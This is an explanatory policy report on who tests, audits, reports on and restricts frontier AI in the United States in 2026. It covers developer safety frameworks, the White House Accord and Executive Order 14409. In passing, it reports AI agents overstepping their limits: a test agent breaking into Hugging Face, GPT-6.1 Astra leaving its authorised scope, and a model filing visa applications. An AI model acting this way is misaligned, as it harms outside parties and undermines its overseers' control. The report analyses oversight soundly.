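# Who is responsible for testing, securing, investigating and restricting frontier AI in the United States

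## What accountability means here, and who the actors are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the United States, several parties share responsibility for the safety of these models, and no single authority oversees them all. Developers, the companies that train the models, run most of the tests and decide when to release a model. Federal agencies examine some models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. Several states have laws that bind developers, and the courts decide who pays when a model causes harm. As of early December 2026, most federal arrangements are voluntary. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes office in January.

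### The four parts of accountability

People use the word "accountability" for anything from openness to good intentions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

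Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires a possible penalty. Bovens thinks it does, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. The penalty can be informal, such as bad publicity, and it can come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Publishing a document for the general public does not by itself meet his definition, because the document may never reach anyone with the standing to question its author.

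Bovens' definition covers conduct that has already happened. For frontier AI, it is often unclear whether anyone had to run a given test or send a given report, so the definition must first include a duty to act. Accountability then has four parts: a duty to do something, a duty to explain what was done, someone with the right to check, and a consequence for failure. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, describes a chain similar to the last three, in which disclosure supports independent evaluation and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability.

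A company can have a duty to act without the other parts of accountability. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before releasing it. It has given itself a duty to test, but it promised nothing about the results, so it doesn't have to report them to anyone. Outsiders have no right to see its records, so they can't confirm that the tests took place. If it skips the tests and somebody finds out, it loses some reputation at most.

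### The functions and the actors

A developer may be fully accountable for one task and not at all for another, so it helps to take the work apart:

- Testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves, especially before anyone outside the developer has it.
- Audit establishes whether a developer's controls exist and work. An auditor may look mainly at procedures and records and leave the model itself to testers.
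- Security covers protection of the model against thieves and against users who want to misuse it.
- Reporting means telling a particular body that something has gone wrong.
- Investigation means finding out why, with the developer's cooperation or without it.
- Restriction covers delaying a model, limiting who may use it, or shutting it down.
- Liability settles who pays for harm and whom the state can prosecute.

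Developers come first in nearly every area of responsibility because they hold the models and the records, and employ most of the people who understand them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Outside evaluators test models, and external auditors check controls. Evaluators usually work by agreement with the developer, so the developer can decline. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which advocates outside scrutiny, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

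The Commerce Department has a small AI testing centre, CAISSI, and the National Security Agency assesses models' cyber capabilities. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can investigate companies under laws that long predate frontier AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that coordinates federal AI policy.

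Congress can create new duties for every developer in the country, which none of these agencies can do alone. But in early December the Associated Press found no consensus there on the core ideas for a law or on preemption, meaning whether federal rules should displace those of the states. The November elections changed who will decide. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also think the states may move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won the attorney general's office in five more states. Attorneys general bring cases on a state's behalf. The courts hear those cases and private lawsuits, and also decide whether a president or an agency has exceeded its powers.

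### Where a duty gets its force

A statute, passed by Congress or by a state legislature, is the strongest source of obligation below the Constitution. It binds everyone it covers, including companies that object, and it lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress has passed no statute requiring tests of frontier models before release. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Congressional Research Service described such a requirement as something Congress might consider.

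A regulation is a rule issued by an agency rather than a legislature. It binds companies much as a statute does, but the agency can issue it only under authority granted by a statute, and a court can strike down a regulation that exceeds that authority.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service observed that these agreements did not cover the other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

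An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it binds agencies and affects companies only indirectly. For example, an order of July 2025 told the government to buy only language models that follow certain "unbiased AI principles", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer that doesn't want federal customers could ignore it. Courts can also strike down a purchasing order that conflicts with a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) describes an order by President Clinton against federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. An appeals court found it invalid because it conflicted with labour law.

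A president can command a company directly only if the Constitution or a statute grants the power. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from halting production. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, now the leading case, the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither source authorised it. Courts have since relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and that when Congress has said nothing, the result depends heavily on circumstances. A president who wants AI developers to hand over test results therefore does best to look for a statute that already allows the demand.

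A later president can also generally revoke or modify any executive order (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*), whereas repealing or amending a statute takes a new act of Congress.

A voluntary pledge is the weakest of the five because the pledge alone gives a regulator nothing to enforce, even if it describes the right conduct in detail and a company keeps it for years.

### From training to public release

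Developers train a frontier model by using computers to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can in principle run the model, so theft is a danger as soon as a useful version exists. Employees then test the model and use it inside the company, often to write software. Some developers also give access to selected outsiders, such as evaluators, government agencies or operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing the model publicly. These stages overlap, since staff may test and use early versions while training continues.

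Harm can occur at any of these stages. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test of hacking ability and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. No customer had misused a model, and a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

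The timing of a check matters as much as its legal force, and the existing federal arrangement comes late. Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, a developer may volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time.

### Cars, drugs and aircraft

Federal agencies have more power over other dangerous products than over frontier AI. Carmakers in the United States need no permission to sell a new model, but they must certify that it meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, a practice that ABC News contrasts with the treatment of AI in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Drugs and aircraft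 need pre-clearance, meaning that an authority must approve them before release. The Food and Drug Administration weighs evidence from clinical trials before a company may market a new drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Frontier models have no comparable federal safety standard, and Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out pre-clearance, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Practice may be stricter than the order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is commentators' interpretation of informal pressure, which gives a developer no published test to pass and no procedure for appeal. The comparison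 with cars is also limited, because engineers broadly agree on how to measure a collision, while researchers find AI models harder to understand as they grow more powerful. An agency with power to approve models would still have to work out what counts as a pass.

### From the pledges of 2023 to the return of the question in 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* included internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The legal news service JD Supra described the duties as non-binding. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, pointed out that they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which left out every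 model already on the market. On 30 October President Biden went further with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on developers under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies working on the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and what red-team tests had found (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws). Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order created a duty to explain and named a recipient, but its duty to act was weaker. Until NIST issued testing guidance, a company had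 to report the results of specified red-team tests that it had conducted, but the reporting section did not plainly require it to conduct any. That section also did not empower the Commerce Department to stop a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). He considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive, and he could end it without a vote in Congress. Three days later he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and a White House plan that July aimed to cut "red tape and onerous regulation". The administration changed course in 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose abilities raised security concerns. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, brought back an early look at new models, but it invited developers to take part and emphasized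 cyberattacks. After AI agents broke into outside systems over the summer, the heads of six companies joined Trump on 29 September in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside auditors. ABC News reported that in early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

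## What the companies answer for: their own tests, release decisions and the White House accord

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The company decides for itself, using tests and limits of its own choosing. Most large developers have published those limits in a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Since September 2026, six companies have also promised in the White House Accord to have their controls checked by outsiders and overseen by their boards.

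### How a developer decides to release a model

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compared the companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight. The details differ by company. OpenAI's process is a convenient example because its two latest decisions are unusually well documented.

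Company staff start by testing the model's capabilities on tasks in areas where it could do great harm, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score can be misleading, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail a hacking test even though it has the skill. A user who gets round the refusals would then have a much more capable model than the test results suggested. According to METR, developers therefore commonly intend to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or testing a version that doesn't refuse.

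Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This rule matters because, as the Hugging Face breach showed, a model can do damage while still in testing.

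A threshold is a description in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model's scores meet it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Two careful reviewers could disagree about how well protected the target must be and how much guidance counts as "little".

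If the model has reached a threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that blocks dangerous exchanges, monitor for suspicious behaviour, or limit some functions to vetted customers. Reviewers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which is often harder than judging whether the model is dangerous. The framework's standard, "sufficiently minimized", does not include a number for them to apply.

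The last step is the system card, in which the developer reports its tests on that model. System cards have become the main public source on what frontier models can do, but the company chooses which results to include and how to describe them, and readers can't rerun a test on a version of the model that only the company holds. A card can also come out after the model does. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent document, about three weeks later.

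State and European law now cover some of these practices. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds of computing power. To judge whether OpenAI has broken a promise, a reader first needs to know which document contains it.

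### Who signs off, and who could overrule them

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, "provides oversight". Read alone, the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to the executives and seems to give the directors only an observer's role.

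OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its power from terms set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, and it needed both attorneys general not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Under those terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and may require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

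So the committee can stop a release over the executives' objections. This is the firmest check inside any of the three companies, because OpenAI made the promise to officials who supervise charities and can go to court. But no stated test obliges the committee to stop a release, and its members are directors of the organisation whose products they review. It also depends on what the staff tell it.

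Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board could overrule the chief executive or replace him. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. It has no direct say over a release but can influence one through the directors it picks.

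Google spreads the responsibility more widely. Its Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version listed two councils at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and one at Google itself as examples. Google's chief executive and the board of its parent, Alphabet, stand above them. An outsider can't easily tell which person would answer for a bad decision.

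At all three companies, everyone with the power to block a release is inside the corporate structure, where they can face commercial pressure. Their sign-off is also of little use if staff concerns don't reach them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on OpenAI emails, that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. The newspaper also reported that executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

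### GPT-6 Astra: released at the "Critical" level

OpenAI's rule on Critical models stayed theoretical until the summer of 2026. In early August, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary cybersecurity tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to assess the model before release.

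On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra, given suitable tools, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every move. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Two days later the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers may use the full cyber functions. OpenAI also monitors the model for signs that it has broken through its safeguards, and one of its vice presidents warned that the measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

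Under OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that the company may develop or release a model only with stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed that rule as written. Whether the safeguards were strong enough is a separate question, and OpenAI decided that itself, having also written the threshold and run the tests.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. It said in August that it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The changes it described made the protections stricter. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%, which suggests the changes were not just for appearances. But nothing in the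 framework itself prevents OpenAI from loosening its rules while a model is at a threshold.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in. For example, an agent with that fault might be asked to repair one program and go into other systems without permission to do it. In November OpenAI discussed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safety reviews at each stage from research through internal use to public release.

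The main worry with GPT-6 Astra was what a malicious user could do with it, and OpenAI could reduce that risk by refusing some requests and limiting access. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, might overstep while working for an honest customer, and vetting customers does little to reduce that risk.

This is the best evidence for leaving the decision to the developer. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market without a federal order to do so. But others had little control over the decision. The public learned of it from a newspaper, and OpenAI could have decided otherwise and remains free to release the model when it judges the fault repaired. Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using a model internally.

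### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the unconditional commitment, it publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular reports on the risks of its models.

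The company's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its place at the frontier, where it can do useful safety research. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but too few had. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company out of five or six may give the world little extra time.

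The objection to this exception is that frontier developers usually have a rival close behind, so a pledge that lapses under close competition will seldom bind. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

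Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the change. MIT Technology Review's *How's AI self-regulation going?* (2024) found the same weakness in the Biden administration's voluntary commitments a year after companies made them. The pledges had done some good, and companies had put more effort into red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but they could abandon any of it without real consequences.

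In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace and committed the company to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the access as "employee-like". An evaluator with that access, which still depends on the company's invitation, could see early test results and internal discussions that never appear in a system card.

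### The White House Accord

The Accord followed on 29 September. Trump signed it after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen executives, along with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the pledges of 2023, are not among the signatories. The text fits on one page and sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

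1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
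4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

Banks and listed companies have used this design for decades. Its premise, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, is that management shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own controls work. The first two layers mostly describe what frontier developers already do. Anthropic and OpenAI had also committed to outside evaluators before they signed, and Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that the Accord goes little further than the companies' existing promises. It may add more at companies that had promised less.

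The White House accord is weakly worded. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, examined the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The official would strike both words from a real agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief. The accord uses "will" where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the closing passage, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", though it gives no date or measure for that commitment.

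The dates came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
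| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement it still called nonbinding. That seems right, because journalists and members of Congress can now ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be revealing. The order of the dates is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. A company may therefore hire someone to check its controls before it has settled what they must achieve. The board committees might also meet before the auditors have had time to find anything.

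### What the Accord leaves out

Even if all six companies met every deadline, an outsider would have trouble telling whether their models were safer, because the Accord lacks four things that make an audit informative.

The audit has no common standard. The auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A developer with modest controls that work perfectly could do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The companies have promised to develop standards together, but this carries legal risk because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

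The government does not appoint the auditor or approve the company's choice. Business Standard also notes that the Accord prescribes no single testing method. One company could hire specialists to attack its models for three months, another could pay a consultancy to read its policies, and both could report a successful audit.

The companies do not have to publish the results or send them to the government. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the public may hear only that an audit took place. The Accord also carries no penalties. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* contrasts this with banking, where the European Central Bank has given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Unlike a bank, which answers to a supervisor, a company under the Accord answers to its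 own directors, although a regulator might take an interest if the company publicly claimed an audit that never happened.

### When the company picks and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason not to upset it, even if nobody is corrupt. A company can talk to several audit firms and choose the one whose approach it finds most comfortable. It can also limit the audit to systems it is confident in, or respond slowly to requests for records. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and other developers may notice. The market has only a handful of possible clients, so a lost client would be hard to replace.

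The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, required the lead partners on an audit to rotate, and created a board to inspect auditors.

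The Accord borrows one piece of that system, the independent board committee. The committee is to oversee the auditors, receive their reports and make sure problems get fixed, but the Accord does not give it the power to choose the external auditor. The Accord also sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, conflicts of interest or other paid work, according to an article in National Law Review. The article suggests that Congress or regulators could supply minimum standards for independence, testing and reporting. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. California has passed a law on standards for AI auditors.

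Khanna's proposal would help most with suppressed findings, since a company couldn't hide a report that the agency already had. It would help less if a timid auditor never wrote the finding down. Preventing that would require someone other than the company to choose the auditor, or a public body with the power to inspect auditors' work and disqualify them. Paying auditors from a common fund and having an outside body assign them to companies would more completely remove their incentive to please the companies, but would also require an administrator whom both the companies and the government trusted.

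Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials had long been suspicious of the groups best suited to audit AI companies. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Having the government appoint auditors would remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own, but an administration might exclude some of the most experienced people on political grounds.

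Greater access can also make evaluators less independent. An evaluator embedded with the developers will see far more than a visitor who reads documents for a week. After a year in the same office, the evaluator may also come to share the developers' view of which risks are acceptable. Rotating evaluators helps, but it removes people just as they begin to understand the systems. The Accord doesn't address this problem, which no arrangement solves entirely.

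### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which follows up on the Accord. Its name reflects his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton is the chair, and Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

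The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for a report to the president, due in mid-February 2027. The report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At the same meeting, the force commissioned a second study from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

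Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force's first action came after this incident, when its leaders told AI companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

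They did not say what would happen to a company that failed. The force is not backed by statute. It can coordinate agencies, request reports and call in chief executives, but it can't fine a company or order it to hold back a model. Its charter proposes studying whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches, and attendees at its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

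The force has no formal power, but it can still harm a developer. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies under its own statute, and the Pentagon is a large customer, so a chief executive has reason to listen when Clayton calls. But this influence depends on who holds the offices and what they care about at the time, and it gives companies no fixed rule to follow. Clayton has said he expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and he points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk management. Unlike the force, both agencies can punish a firm when dialogue fails.

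### The case for self-policing

Supporters of the Accord argue that developers know their systems best and can change a safeguard within days of finding a flaw, whereas an agency may need years to change a regulation. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. A rule that prescribed particular technical protections in 2024 would hardly have covered swarms of agents breaking out of a test environment. National Law Review draws a narrower conclusion, that the government could require effective controls and independent tests while leaving the technical details to companies. That approach would still involve a law, and the Accord itself acknowledges that codifying its steps "may make sense" over time.

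Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies are also building technology to make AI safer. A commercial version of this argument is that customers won't trust an agent that accesses other people's systems without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this version well, since the fault that stopped its release would have bothered paying customers. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer buying a hacking agent. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly objects that the public bears the consequences of decisions developers make while racing one another.

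The administration adds that the United States must stay ahead of China and that mandatory checks would slow American companies. Mark Zuckerberg presents the Accord as a beginning and has said, in effect, that it will not be the only step. Six rival companies did agree in one afternoon to a structure that Congress had failed to put into law, and we may learn more from an audit in January, even an imperfect one, than by waiting until 2029 for a perfect statute.

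Sacks argues that companies already face punishment under existing security laws if they neglect the dangers, so they have every reason to be careful without new rules. Safety advocates answer that those laws take effect only after the damage. That may be acceptable for ordinary harms, because the prospect of paying makes companies cautious and the victims get compensation. Acting only after the damage works poorly when the harm is so large that the company could never pay for it.

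## Government testing before release: Executive Order 14409 and the Commerce Department's testing centre

The federal government has two main ways of testing frontier AI models before release. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, assesses how good a new model is at hacking. CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, assesses a wider range of dangers under agreements with individual developers. Developers can decline to take part in either.

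### What section 3 of the order sets up

Most of the order of 2 June 2026 concerns the defence of computer systems, but Section 3 deals with new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to create a test of models' hacking ability and a procedure for developers who want to take part. The departments are the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure). NIST, CAISI's parent body, had only a consulting role, as did several White House officials.

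The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not among those consulted, so the government's civilian measurement specialists have no named part in the decision. Read strictly, the order lets the Director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it as also giving the Director the final decision on each model, which is the usual reading.

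A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these organisations together, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

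Section 3 sets out no response to a worrying result. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section sets no pass mark for release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to sue, and neither can a member of the public who thinks the NSA has overlooked a model.

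### When the 30 days start and what they allow

The order does not guarantee the government 30 days with a model, and the 30 days are not counted back from public release, although people often describe the order as giving the government 30 days before the public gets the model. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, got the date wrong when it summarised the order as a request for previews of powerful models before public release.

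The government's access period is counted back from the planned release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, about two months before the public gets it. The common description, which counts the period back from public release, is correct if partners and the public get the model on the same day.

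The order sets a maximum review period of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could offer five days and still follow the order's framework. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the testers to finish before releasing the model. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the scheme includes reviews too short to identify the risks, narrow criteria, and developers who decline to join.

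Testing time matters more as companies release agents, which carry out long series of steps without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press, for *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it made a serious mistake on the way. To catch such mistakes, testers have to examine the whole sequence of actions, which is a lot to do in a few days.

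### Two imagined models

For example, a developer might notice in early tests that its model is unusually good at breaking into computers and ask the government for a determination. NSA staff would then run the benchmark. If the model passed the threshold, the developer could offer the government 20 days of access. Government specialists could use that time to learn what kinds of flaw the model finds and start repairing the systems most exposed to it. The developer could then give the model to a few trusted partners, such as a power company and a large software maker, and later release a restricted version to the public.

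If the testers discover on the eighteenth day that a user can easily get round the restrictions, they can tell the developer and ask it to wait. Section 3 gives them no stronger power, although the government has other legal tools for stopping a release. The NSA can get early access through the framework only if the developer asks for a determination.

A model could be mediocre at hacking but give a person with little training real help in making a dangerous virus. It would score below the cyber threshold, so the NSA would not designate it and the order's offer of early access would not apply. CAISSI could test it if the developer had an agreement with the centre and handed the model over in time. Otherwise, the developer's staff and any evaluators they invited might be the only people to look for the danger before release.

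It was reasonable for the administration to start with hacking, because Mythos had just shown what a capable model could do and the NSA knows far more about computer intrusion than about biological viruses. But the order's most formal federal review covers only hacking, and developers can't opt into it for other dangers.

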